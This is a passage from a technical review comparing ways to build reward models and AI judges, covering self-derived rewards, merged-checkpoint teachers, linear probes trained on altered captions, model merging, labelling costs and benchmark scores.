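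Li, Xu and colleagues also report that a prompt can change what the reward favours. They tested this on answers that Cheng and colleagues had generated by having ChatGPT play practitioners in four fields. With the academic prompt, the method preferred the academic answer 76.9% of the time, and each of the other prompts also worked best on its own field. But the prompts came from Cheng and colleagues' paper and are presumably the ones that produced the answers, so a model could pass by matching each answer to its prompt without assessing which answer is better.

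The paper's last experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the original model's own probabilities as the reward. The model's average over five mathematics tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The reward can't have added outside mathematical knowledge, because it is highest for whatever the original model found most probable. Training may have made the model more consistent. In the paper's example, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code partway through a solution, and the trained one doesn't. The experiment had no control run with random rewards, which would show how much of the gain depends on this particular reward.

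The improvement also stops once a policy is the best possible one for this reward. The reward extracted from that policy favours what it already does, so a second round changes nothing. Li, Xu and colleagues call their results initial and warn that a model that rewards itself may amplify its own biases.

### GTR-Turbo: a merged model as teacher

*GTR-Turbo* uses a merge in which no parent was a reward model or judge. It trains vision-language agents, which repeatedly look at an image, write down a thought and choose an action until the task ends. If such agents are trained by reinforcement learning on the task's reward alone, their thoughts can degenerate into repetitive templates, because the reward comes late and doesn't depend directly on the reasoning.

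An earlier method, GTR, had GPT-4o correct the agent's thoughts and trained the agent to imitate the corrections. GTR-Turbo replaces GPT-4o with a merge of the agent's own earlier versions, in a repeating cycle:

1. Merge all the checkpoints saved so far with TIES, giving each the same weight.
2. Let the current agent attempt the task, and record its thoughts, actions and task rewards.
3. Compare its thoughts with what the merged model would have written.
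4. Update the agent using both the task reward and the comparison, and save the new checkpoint.

The comparison in step 3 takes one of two forms. In the imitation version, the merged model writes its own thought about the same image, and the agent learns to reproduce it. In the KL version, the merged model writes nothing. It only assigns probabilities to the tokens of the agent's thought, and the agent's reward becomes

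task reward − β × average over tokens of (log π_agent − log π_merged).

The researchers set β to 1 and count negative values of the penalty as zero. For example, if the agent gave the three tokens of a thought probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the merged model gave them 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, the differences in log probability are 0.12, 0 and 0.69. The penalty is their average, 0.27.

This is the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from a starting policy, except that the reference model keeps improving. The penalty measures agreement with the merged model, so a wrong thought isn't penalized if the merged model would have written it too. The merged model can therefore act as a teacher on one task but not as a general judge. The method also still needs the task's reward, because the merged model's ability at the task comes only from checkpoints trained on that reward.

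In both main tasks, a program supplies the reward. In Points24, the agent sees four playing cards and must build a formula that equals 24. It earns 10 points for success and loses 1 for a wrong formula or an illegal move. In ALFWorld, the agent does chores in a simulated house, earning 50 points for finishing and 1 for each subgoal. The costs below exclude training the agent.

| Training method | Success (%) | Hours | Extra cost |
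|---|---|---|---|
| *Points24* | | | |
| Task reward alone | 4 | 86 | $0 |
| GPT-4o as teacher (GTR) | 41 | 191 | $308 |
| Merged teacher, imitation | 48 | 168 | $217 |
| Merged teacher, KL penalty | 54 | 89 | $115 |
| *ALFWorld* | | | |
| Task reward alone | 8 | 70 | $0 |
| GPT-4o as teacher (GTR) | 16 | 164 | $146 |
| Merged teacher, imitation | 12 | 118 | $152 |
| Merged teacher, KL penalty | 15 | 78 | $101 |

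The agent solved 22% of Points24 before reinforcement learning. Training on the task reward alone destroyed most of that skill, while the merged teacher more than doubled the original success rate. On ALFWorld, the KL version only matched GPT-4o's guidance. The KL version halved training time on both tasks, but the paper's headline 60% cost saving is for Points24. On ALFWorld the saving was 31%, and the imitation version cost slightly more than GPT-4o.

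When the researchers used the fixed starting model as the reference instead of the merged model, they didn't get the same stable improvement, so the merged checkpoints contribute something beyond an ordinary penalty. On a third task, operating Android apps, GTR-Turbo reached 80.2%, compared with 75.0% for PPO without the teacher. The researchers caution that the method can fail when the initial model succeeds less than 5% of the time, because its checkpoints contain too little skill to merge.

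### A merged agent that may check programs

Some of the agents that Yuan and colleagues merged come closer to judging. The parent model for coding had trained alongside a unit tester, a model that writes small tests to run on a program. Yuan and colleagues measured the share of LiveBench coding problems solved with one attempt and with the best of four.

| Model (% solved) | One attempt | Best of four |
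|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.4 | 30.1 |
| Coding agent | 37.7 | 46.0 |
| Merge by DARE with TIES | 35.9 | 46.9 |
| Merge by RAM+ | 40.2 | 46.1 |

Yuan and colleagues don't explain how they choose among the four. Selecting with access to the right answers would probably have improved the base model's score by much more than two points, so each model presumably picks using tests it writes itself. If so, the merges kept much of the coding agent's ability to tell working programs from broken ones, even though none of the parents was a reward model. However, one parent was trained alongside a tester, and running a test is a more reliable way to check a program than relying on a model's judgment.

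### Training a small head on altered captions

A developer can also add a reward head to an ordinary model without asking anyone to compare answers. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) do this without merging in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They freeze a Qwen3-VL vision-language model and train a probe, a single linear layer, on its internal representations. The smallest model's probe has only 2,048 weights.

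The probe learns from captions of web images. A program makes a faulty copy of each caption, for instance by changing "a red fence" to "a blue fence", and the Bradley–Terry loss trains the probe to score the original higher. Other copies have shuffled sentences or an ending from another image's caption. The program can build 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. These pairs are still comparisons, but the better caption is known from how the program made the pair.

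The probe's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of faulty answers. Changing one word in a correct answer keeps author, length and style constant. When Li, Fan and colleagues instead paired human captions with captions by a model, which differed in all three, the probe learned those differences and scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance.

| Judge (% correct) | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MMRB2 |
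|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 4-billion-weight model, probability of the answer | 52.5 | 57.1 | – |
| Probe on the same model | 68.0 | 72.4 | – |
| Probe on the 32-billion-weight model | 72.4 | 73.3 | 59.9 |
| The 32-billion-weight model, prompted to judge | – | – | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 72.8 | 59.7 |

The method of Li, Xu and colleagues, which scores an answer by its probability, ranked text answers about as well as trained reward models did, but on answers about images it is only a little better than guessing (first row). Prompting beats the probe by almost five points in the one direct comparison, but the prompted model has to write out a judgement for each order of the two answers, while the probe needs one pass per answer.

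The probe depends on some human labels, because Li, Fan and colleagues used Multimodal RewardBench to choose which layer it reads. Only the other two benchmarks are therefore independent tests. The best layer was 4 to 12 layers below the top, depending on the model. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the best layer beat the last layer by 5.8 points on the categories that the training could affect.

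Benchmark scores are also little guide to what a probe has learned. Li, Fan and colleagues trained one probe on the quarter of the altered captions whose changes were most visible to CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image, and a second on the quarter whose changes were least visible. The probes effectively tied on those same categories, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the second probe scored higher on hallucination pairs, 78.4% to 72.0%, but the first scored higher on reasoning pairs, 63.4% to 56.8%.

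Best-of-16 tests were less encouraging. Choosing captions with the probes didn't reduce invented objects below the rate in the model's default caption. On hard questions about images, choosing answers with a probe scored 10.8 points higher than taking the most common answer. Using the untrained model's probabilities scored 9.2 points higher, a difference from the probe that could be due to chance. Li, Fan and colleagues then retrained the probe on the model's own answers, which automatic checks had marked right or wrong. This cut the share of captions with invented objects by 5.1 points, but the new probe did worse on VL-RewardBench. The same automatic check supplied the caption labels and measured the improvement, so the captions may not be more accurate in other ways.

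### Merges that remain untested

No published study appears to merge ordinary language models and test the result as a general judge, whether by token probabilities or by prompting. *Merge and Guide* (2025) uses a similar technique. It merges value models, which steer a language model's writing towards a chosen reward, and finds that the merged model performs about as well as an ensemble. But those value models were built for particular rewards, so the study doesn't cover the strict case of merging ordinary language models.

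A little algebra suggests what to expect from the probabilities. Suppose the merged model's raw outputs are the weighted average of its parents' outputs, which is at best approximately true. Then

log π_merge(y | x) = Σ λᵢ log πᵢ(y | x) + Σ c_t,

where c_t is zero at tokens where the parents' predictions agree and positive where they differ. If only two next tokens are possible and the parents give one of them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, an equal merge gives it 0.75. Averaging their log-probabilities would give 0.67. An answer can therefore gain score just because the parents disagree about how it should continue. The linear reward models described earlier don't have this problem when averaged.

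A developer could instead score an answer by how much more likely it is under the merged model than under the base model, following the token-level reward that Pan and colleagues describe. This would remove some of the reward an answer gets just for using common wording. The developer could also train a caption-style probe on a middle layer of a merged model, which might avoid the last-layer damage that ruined some of the translation merges.

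A first experiment could use models Lin and colleagues already had. It would merge MetaMath with their instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 model from before its reward training, then use the probabilities the merged model assigns to choose among the same 16 answers to each GSM8K problem. The results could be compared with those of their original reward model and of that reward model merged with MetaMath. Scoring the answers with MetaMath and the instruction-tuned model separately would show whether merging helped.

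## Data, cost and accuracy compared with training a reward model

Merging two existing models avoids a training run, but developers will usually still want labelled pairs to choose the merge settings. No formula gives the right merge coefficient in advance, and methods that trim or delete weight changes also require choosing what share of the changes to keep. Both of the main experiments that gave a reward model a new subject or a new kind of input used labelled pairs to choose these settings.

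### Choosing λ with labelled pairs

Lin and colleagues used the mathematics and code pairs of Auto-J Eval for this purpose. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, built that test from 58 kinds of request, with 24 pairs of answers for each, or 1,392 pairs in all. People marked one answer in each pair as better, or called it a tie. (Lin and colleagues name GPT-4 as the annotator, but GPT-4's judgements went into a separate training set.)

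Lin and colleagues used tiny subsets of the test. The full test seems to contain 72 exam questions and 120 coding questions, because the published scores for those groups are all multiples of 1/72 or 1/120. Lin and colleagues dropped the ties, which make up 27% of the whole test, and kept only the mathematical exam questions. This apparently left the 32 mathematics pairs and 84 code pairs mentioned earlier. Two of their mathematics scores, 90.2 and 84.2, are impossible with 32 pairs. They are probably misprints for 90.6 and 84.4, since the model with the second score gets 84.4 elsewhere in the paper.

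The three-point gain from merging with MAmmoTH at λ = 0.35 is a difference of one pair out of 32. These pairs therefore give almost no reason to prefer 0.35 to 0, even though the same merge gained 17 points on RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

A short calculation shows how many pairs a developer needs. Suppose that changing λ corrects a share b of the pairs and spoils a share c, so that accuracy rises by b − c. To put this gain two standard errors above zero, she needs about

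n = 4 (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)² pairs.

| Corrected (b) | Spoiled (c) | Gain in accuracy | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 17 points | 28 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 236 |
| 4% | 2% | 2 points | 596 |

A few dozen preference pairs can be enough to detect a very large improvement, provided they resemble the pairs on which the improvement occurs, but choosing between λ = 0.30 and λ = 0.35 requires hundreds of pairs.

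Li and colleagues did use hundreds. They sampled 400 pairs from RLAIF-V, whose labels come from an open vision-language model that checks each claim in an answer. For each text reward model they tried 11 values of λ with weighted averaging, 11 with task arithmetic, and 12 combinations of settings with each of the other three recipes, which makes 58 merges. Accuracy on the 400 pairs ranged only from 46.5% to 58.0%, and each figure has a sampling error of about five points either way. If 58 judges had guessed independently, the best of them would be expected to score about 56%. (Neighbouring settings make similar choices, so the real figure would be somewhat lower.)

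These pairs were a weak test for choosing between merge settings. In task arithmetic, λ = 0 adds neither parent's changes, so the merged model keeps the pretrained base model's language layers, with the vision model's image encoder and the reward model's head attached. For Tulu-2.5-RM, this setting scored 55.3%, the same as λ = 1. Li and colleagues needed another 100 pairs to break the tie in favour of λ = 1.

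The pairs were more useful for choosing between recipes. DARE with task arithmetic scored highest on them for both reward models, and on VL-RewardBench it ranked first with one and second with the other. But with Tulu-3-RM, the same recipe does worse on TextVQA than picking answers at random. The developer could not have predicted this from the 400 pairs, whose answers are longer than TextVQA's.

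The best settings also changed from one benchmark to the next. With Tulu-2.5-RM, a different recipe scored best on each of the four tests. For DARE with task arithmetic, λ hardly mattered on VL-RewardBench, but λ = 1 was clearly the best of three values on MMMU-Pro's standard set. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of validation set is important and leave it for future work. Developers should take validation pairs from the task they intend the model for, and test the chosen merge on pairs not used to choose it.

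### Fine-tuning on the same small set

A developer who already has labelled pairs could train on them. Lin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their LLaMA-2 reward model on the Auto-J mathematics pairs and, separately, on the Auto-J code pairs.

| Test (% correct) | Original reward model | Fine-tuned on mathematics pairs | Fine-tuned on code pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mathematics | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.9 |
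| RewardBench, code | 78.9 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| RewardBench, Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Best-of-16, GSM8K | 35.3 | 35.2 | – |
| Best-of-16, MBPP | 17.2 | – | 17.2 |
| Auto-J Eval, mathematics | 84.4 | 90.2 (training pairs) | 84.4 |
| Auto-J Eval, code | 76.2 | 76.2 | 89.3 (training pairs) |

Fine-tuning on mathematics corrected a net two of RewardBench's 447 mathematics pairs, whereas merging with MAmmoTH corrected 76. Lin and colleagues conclude that the labelled pairs are better used to choose λ.

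The training runs were very short, however. With a batch size of 8 and one pass through the data, 32 mathematics pairs make four training steps and 84 code pairs make eleven. Using every exam and coding question in Auto-J Eval would have extended the runs to only nine and fifteen steps. The original reward model was trained on UltraFeedback for about 2,000 steps, with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which was lowered to 10⁻⁶ for the small sets. Optimisers of the Adam family, the usual choice for language models, move a weight by roughly the learning rate in each step. Four steps would therefore move it by about 0.000004, which is 0.02% of a weight of 0.02.

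Such small changes can still add up over seven billion weights, and they did in the code run. The fine-tuned model ranked 75 of its 84 training pairs correctly, up from 64, but its accuracy on RewardBench's code pairs didn't improve, so the gain didn't carry over to new problems. In the mathematics run, fine-tuning corrected the model's ranking of only about two training pairs, so the run is a weak test of how much a model can learn from 32 pairs.

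The comparison also leaves out most of the data behind the merge. The code model was trained on about 185,000 worked examples, and merging brought the effect of that training into the reward model, while fine-tuning used 84 preference pairs. A developer with the 185,000 examples could instead have turned many of them into preference pairs by having a model attempt each problem and pairing a correct attempt with a wrong one.

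A fair experiment would give both methods the same labelled pairs and use held-out pairs to choose among several learning rates and numbers of passes. It would mix in some general preference data, so that the model doesn't forget its old skills, and repeat each run with different random seeds. Most usefully, it would vary the number of pairs, say from 30 to 10,000, to find the point at which training overtakes merging. Developers need to know that number, and Lin and colleagues' single comparison shows only that it is larger than their handful of pairs, for one set of training choices. The experiment should also fine-tune the merged model, because a developer can use both methods.

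### A worked example of the costs

A developer who wants a reward model with 7 billion weights to judge answers in a new subject can merge two existing models. The merge is a single weighted sum of their weights, which an ordinary computer can compute in minutes. NTU Miulab, the university group behind DogeRM, offers the project's reward model and code model on Hugging Face, so anyone can repeat the DogeRM merge without training anything.

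If the parent models don't already exist, they have to be trained first. Lin and colleagues spent 2 hours teaching LLaMA-2 to follow instructions, 8 hours training it as a reward model and 12 hours training the code model. They used V100s, an older type of graphics processor (GPU), but don't say how many. The example below assumes eight. It takes its price from *GTR-Turbo*, where the extra costs work out at $1.29 per hour of training, apparently the rent for one GPU. At that price, 22 hours on eight GPUs would cost $227.

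Labels are harder to price. Lambert's figure of roughly $500,000 for a smaller contract doesn't include the number of comparisons it buys. The example assumes illustrative prices of $10 for each comparison by an expert and one cent for each comparison by an AI model. At $10 each, the contract would buy 50,000 expert comparisons. Every route includes 400 expert comparisons for choosing settings and testing the result.

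| Route | Labels | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two existing models | $4,000 | $4 | $4,004 |
| Train both parents, then merge | $4,000 | $231 | $4,231 |
| Train on 10,000 AI-labelled pairs | $4,100 | $13 | $4,113 |
| Train on 10,000 expert-labelled pairs | $104,000 | $13 | $104,013 |

The $4 covers scoring the 400 pairs at 21 values of λ, which would take about three GPU-hours. The $13 is based on Lin and colleagues' training speed on UltraFeedback, about 1,000 pairs per GPU-hour. The table leaves out salaries, failed runs and the cost of generating the answers to compare.

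Computing is a minor expense in every row. Training both parents from scratch costs about as much as 23 expert comparisons, so a "training-free" method saves little for models of this size. Merging saves a lot of money only if the alternative is paying experts for thousands of labels. Compared with using AI labels, it saves about $100, so the choice depends on which method produces the more accurate judge. Computing costs grow with model size, but merging larger models also requires larger parents that somebody has trained.

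The example also leaves out the cost of the reward model's general preference data, because Lin and colleagues could download UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had already labeled. A company that wanted its own general preferences in the merge would first have to pay for the labels.

### What trained reward models score

The best contemporary comparison for Lin and colleagues' merges is Eurus-RM-7B, which Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) describe in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*. They started from Mistral-7B and trained on about 803,000 pairs. Of these, 340,000 came from UltraFeedback, 3,000 from a safety dataset and 460,000 from UltraInteract, a new collection of mathematics, coding and logic problems with known solutions. They used a program or a reference answer to identify correct attempts at these problems, so the UltraInteract pairs needed no annotators.

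The table compares RewardBench scores. For the models from Lin and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning column weights mathematics and code equally. The last row comes from a comparison in *Skywork-VL Reward* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), and the row's data size is that of the preference set Skywork published under the same version number.

| Reward model | Preference pairs | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
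|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 reward model | about 64,000 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 73.6 |
| The same, merged with MAmmoTH | no new pairs | 44.7 | 43.8 | 84.7 |
| Mistral reward model, merged with MAmmoTH2-Plus | no new pairs | – | – | 88.8 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | about 803,000 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 87.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 80,000 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |

On reasoning, the Mistral merge slightly outscores Eurus-RM-7B, which has the same base architecture and was trained on nearly half a million reasoning pairs. This is the text comparison most favourable to merging, but the merge gained 30 points on the mathematics pairs where a change in preference for textbook style could raise the score. Best-of-16 results for both reward models on the same sampled answers would be more convincing.

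Training did better than merging in the other columns. Eurus-RM-7B leads the LLaMA-2 merge by 21 points on Chat Hard and 37 on Safety. Merging caused only a small part of those gaps, because the unmerged LLaMA-2 model was already almost as far behind.

Skywork's model scores 12 points higher than the LLaMA-2 merge on reasoning and was trained on a tenth as many pairs as Eurus-RM-7B. The number of pairs therefore isn't the main reason for the progress since 2024. Better base models probably explain much of it, along with more careful data selection. So a merge of newer parents might also score far higher than Lin and colleagues' merges, though if a parent already scores 96.7 on reasoning, adding a mathematics expert could improve its score on this benchmark only a little.

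The choice of loss can matter as much as a merge. For problems with known solutions, Yuan, Cui and colleagues add two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss,

−log σ(r_chosen) − log σ(−r_rejected),

which push correct solutions above zero and wrong ones below it. In the earlier example with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the Bradley–Terry loss was only 0.37. The second added term contributes another 0.91, because the wrong solution still has a positive score. Without these terms, Eurus-RM-7B's reasoning score is 77.5 instead of 87.0, a difference close to the 11 points that merging with MAmmoTH added to the LLaMA-2 model.

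Neither Lin and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report scores on the newer, harder tests. On RewardBench 2, a conventionally trained reward model has the leading score, 84.1%. On RM-Bench, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.1% for a generative judge trained by reinforcement learning, compared with about 70% for the older scalar reward models.

### Trained judges of images

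Wang, Wang and colleagues built Skywork-VL Reward, a reward model for images and text, by ordinary training rather than merging. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on about 190,000 preference pairs, 70% of which include an image. They froze the image encoder and updated the adapter, the language layers and the reward head. The first stage used only pairs with images, and the second added text-only pairs.

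Most of the data came from public sets, including one that GPT-4o had labelled, but annotators also compared about 50,000 answers to mathematics and science problems. At the assumed price of $10 each, those comparisons alone would cost about $500,000.

The table sets this model beside Li and colleagues' highest-scoring merge, and gives each one's starting point.

| Judge (% correct on VL-RewardBench) | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
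|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, prompted | 33.3 | 38.4 | 56.6 | 42.9 |
| Merge of that model with Tulu-3-RM, by TIES | 59.0 | 74.1 | 50.9 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 43.4 | 42.0 | 63.0 | 48.0 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 73.1 |

The trained model leads by 7 points overall, but it gained 25 points over the vision model it started from, while the merged model gained 23 over its own. The two starting models differ by 5 points, so if gains simply added up, the merged model's older parent would account for about 5 of the 7 points. This estimate is rough because the starting scores come from prompting, which works differently from a reward head, and because VL-RewardBench's filter pushed some vision models' scores far below 50%, which exaggerates the gains from both merging and training.

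IXC-2.5-Reward-7B, another trained image reward model, scored 66.3%, almost the same as the merge. It does worse than the merge on hallucination pairs but much better on reasoning and general pairs, so it scores higher when the three categories count equally, at 68.6% against 61.4%.

Neither method improved accuracy on reasoning pairs. Skywork-VL Reward scores 2 points below its base model on them, and the merge scores almost 6 points below its vision parent. All the improvement is on general and hallucination pairs. Skywork's training data includes RLAIF-V, one of the pools the benchmark's designers drew pairs from, so the model was trained on similar answers.

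The caption-trained probe of Li, Fan and colleagues also scores higher than the merge, at 72.4%. It has the advantage of a larger, newer vision model, but its result shows that a developer who wants to avoid human comparisons has cheap alternatives to merging that score higher.

Skywork-VL Reward can also judge text alone, averaging 90.1 on RewardBench, 8 points above its base model. Developers who need one model to judge both text and images have no such evidence for Li and colleagues' merges.

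### Updating and controlling the judge

Once a new specialist model is available, a developer can merge it in and test the result on the same day. Training a reward model on 10,000 preference pairs takes only an hour or two on eight GPUs, but collecting the labels takes weeks with human annotators. An AI model can label that many pairs in hours, which removes most of merging's speed advantage.

When a better base model appears, the advantage shifts to preference data, which works with any base. A merge can't carry a LLaMA-2 reward model's preferences into a newer architecture, so the developer must find or train new models to merge. Skywork's 80,000 text preference pairs, by contrast, come from the project behind its Llama-based reward model, and Wang, Wang and colleagues reused them to train their Qwen-based image judge.

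Training data also gives finer control than merging. When Yuan, Cui and colleagues left 3,000 safety pairs, less than half a percent of the data, out of their mixture, the Safety score fell from 80.7 to 67.7. A developer who finds a weakness in her reward model can therefore write pairs that target it. With a merge, she can change λ, try another recipe or look for a different specialist, but each change affects everything the specialist contributes, including behavior she doesn't want.

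To explain their merges' small losses on Safety, Lin and colleagues cited a finding from Yuan, Cui and colleagues that reward models reason better without safety data. The same ablation in the April 2024 paper contradicts this finding, because the model trained without safety pairs scored lower on reasoning, at 81.7 compared with 87.0. Safety and reasoning may still conflict in a merge, but this experiment doesn't support that.

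A merged model contains weights from every parent, so a developer who plans to release or sell it has to read the licence of each parent and of their shared base. One parent with a non-commercial licence may rule out a commercial merge. Buying labels gives her clearer rights over the data, although the base model's licence still applies. However, merging a released reward model lets her use some of what it learned from private labels that she can't see and may not be able to buy. Skywork, for example, released its image reward model but describes its 50,000 reasoning comparisons as proprietary.

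### AI-labelled preferences as a third option

In the cost example, AI-labelled pairs cost about as much as a merge and give the developer more control, but the labels may not be good enough. In 2023, Li, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 62.3% of Auto-J Eval pairs, with ties allowed as a third verdict. On exam questions, it agreed on only 51.4%. AI labellers are much more capable now, but the result shows that their labels can be worst in the technical subjects where human experts are most expensive.

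For mathematics and code, a developer can label answers without asking an AI model to judge them. Yuan, Cui and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo attempt each problem and checked its attempts against the known solution. If 20 samples contained no correct attempt, they tried again, moving up to GPT-4 Turbo if necessary. For the hardest problems, they showed the model the reference solution and had it write a correct answer based on it. They also discarded programs that failed a syntax check, so that the reward model couldn't rely on an obvious flaw. Their main set contains about 113,000 mathematics pairs and 97,000 coding pairs. Lin and colleagues tested merging in the same two subjects, so the published evidence for subject merges comes from fields where new preference labels are easiest to make automatically.

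When answers can't be checked, preference data depends on the labeller's judgement, and Wang, Liu and colleagues show that a judge can choose the right answer for poor reasons. They split human annotators' explanations into separate points and measured what share of those points a model's explanation included. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The human expert preferred the second response because the first left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, but noted that the second omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 made three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose the second response, but it praised the emoji and labels and made none of the four points.

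A developer who used only the verdicts would see no difference between the two labellers on this pair, but would see one on pairs where the response with the emoji breaks the limit. A reward model trained on o3-mini's labels could then learn to reward emoji, and collecting more labels wouldn't fix this because the errors follow a pattern. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that even the best models they tested recovered about 40% of the human annotators' points, and they argue that human annotation will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. However, models can have good reasons that the annotators didn't write down, so this measure probably understates how well the models judge.

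Their solution uses more human information. They trained a generative judge with a reward that multiplies a score for the correct verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons match the human ones, so a correct verdict reached by luck earns little. This raised the share of human points the judge recovered from 25% to 37% and beat training on verdicts alone by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench, another difficult test for judges. They then used the judge to train a policy, which improved by 7% on creative writing tasks. The training data consisted of human preferences with written explanations, the most expensive kind of label, which neither merging nor AI labelling supplies.
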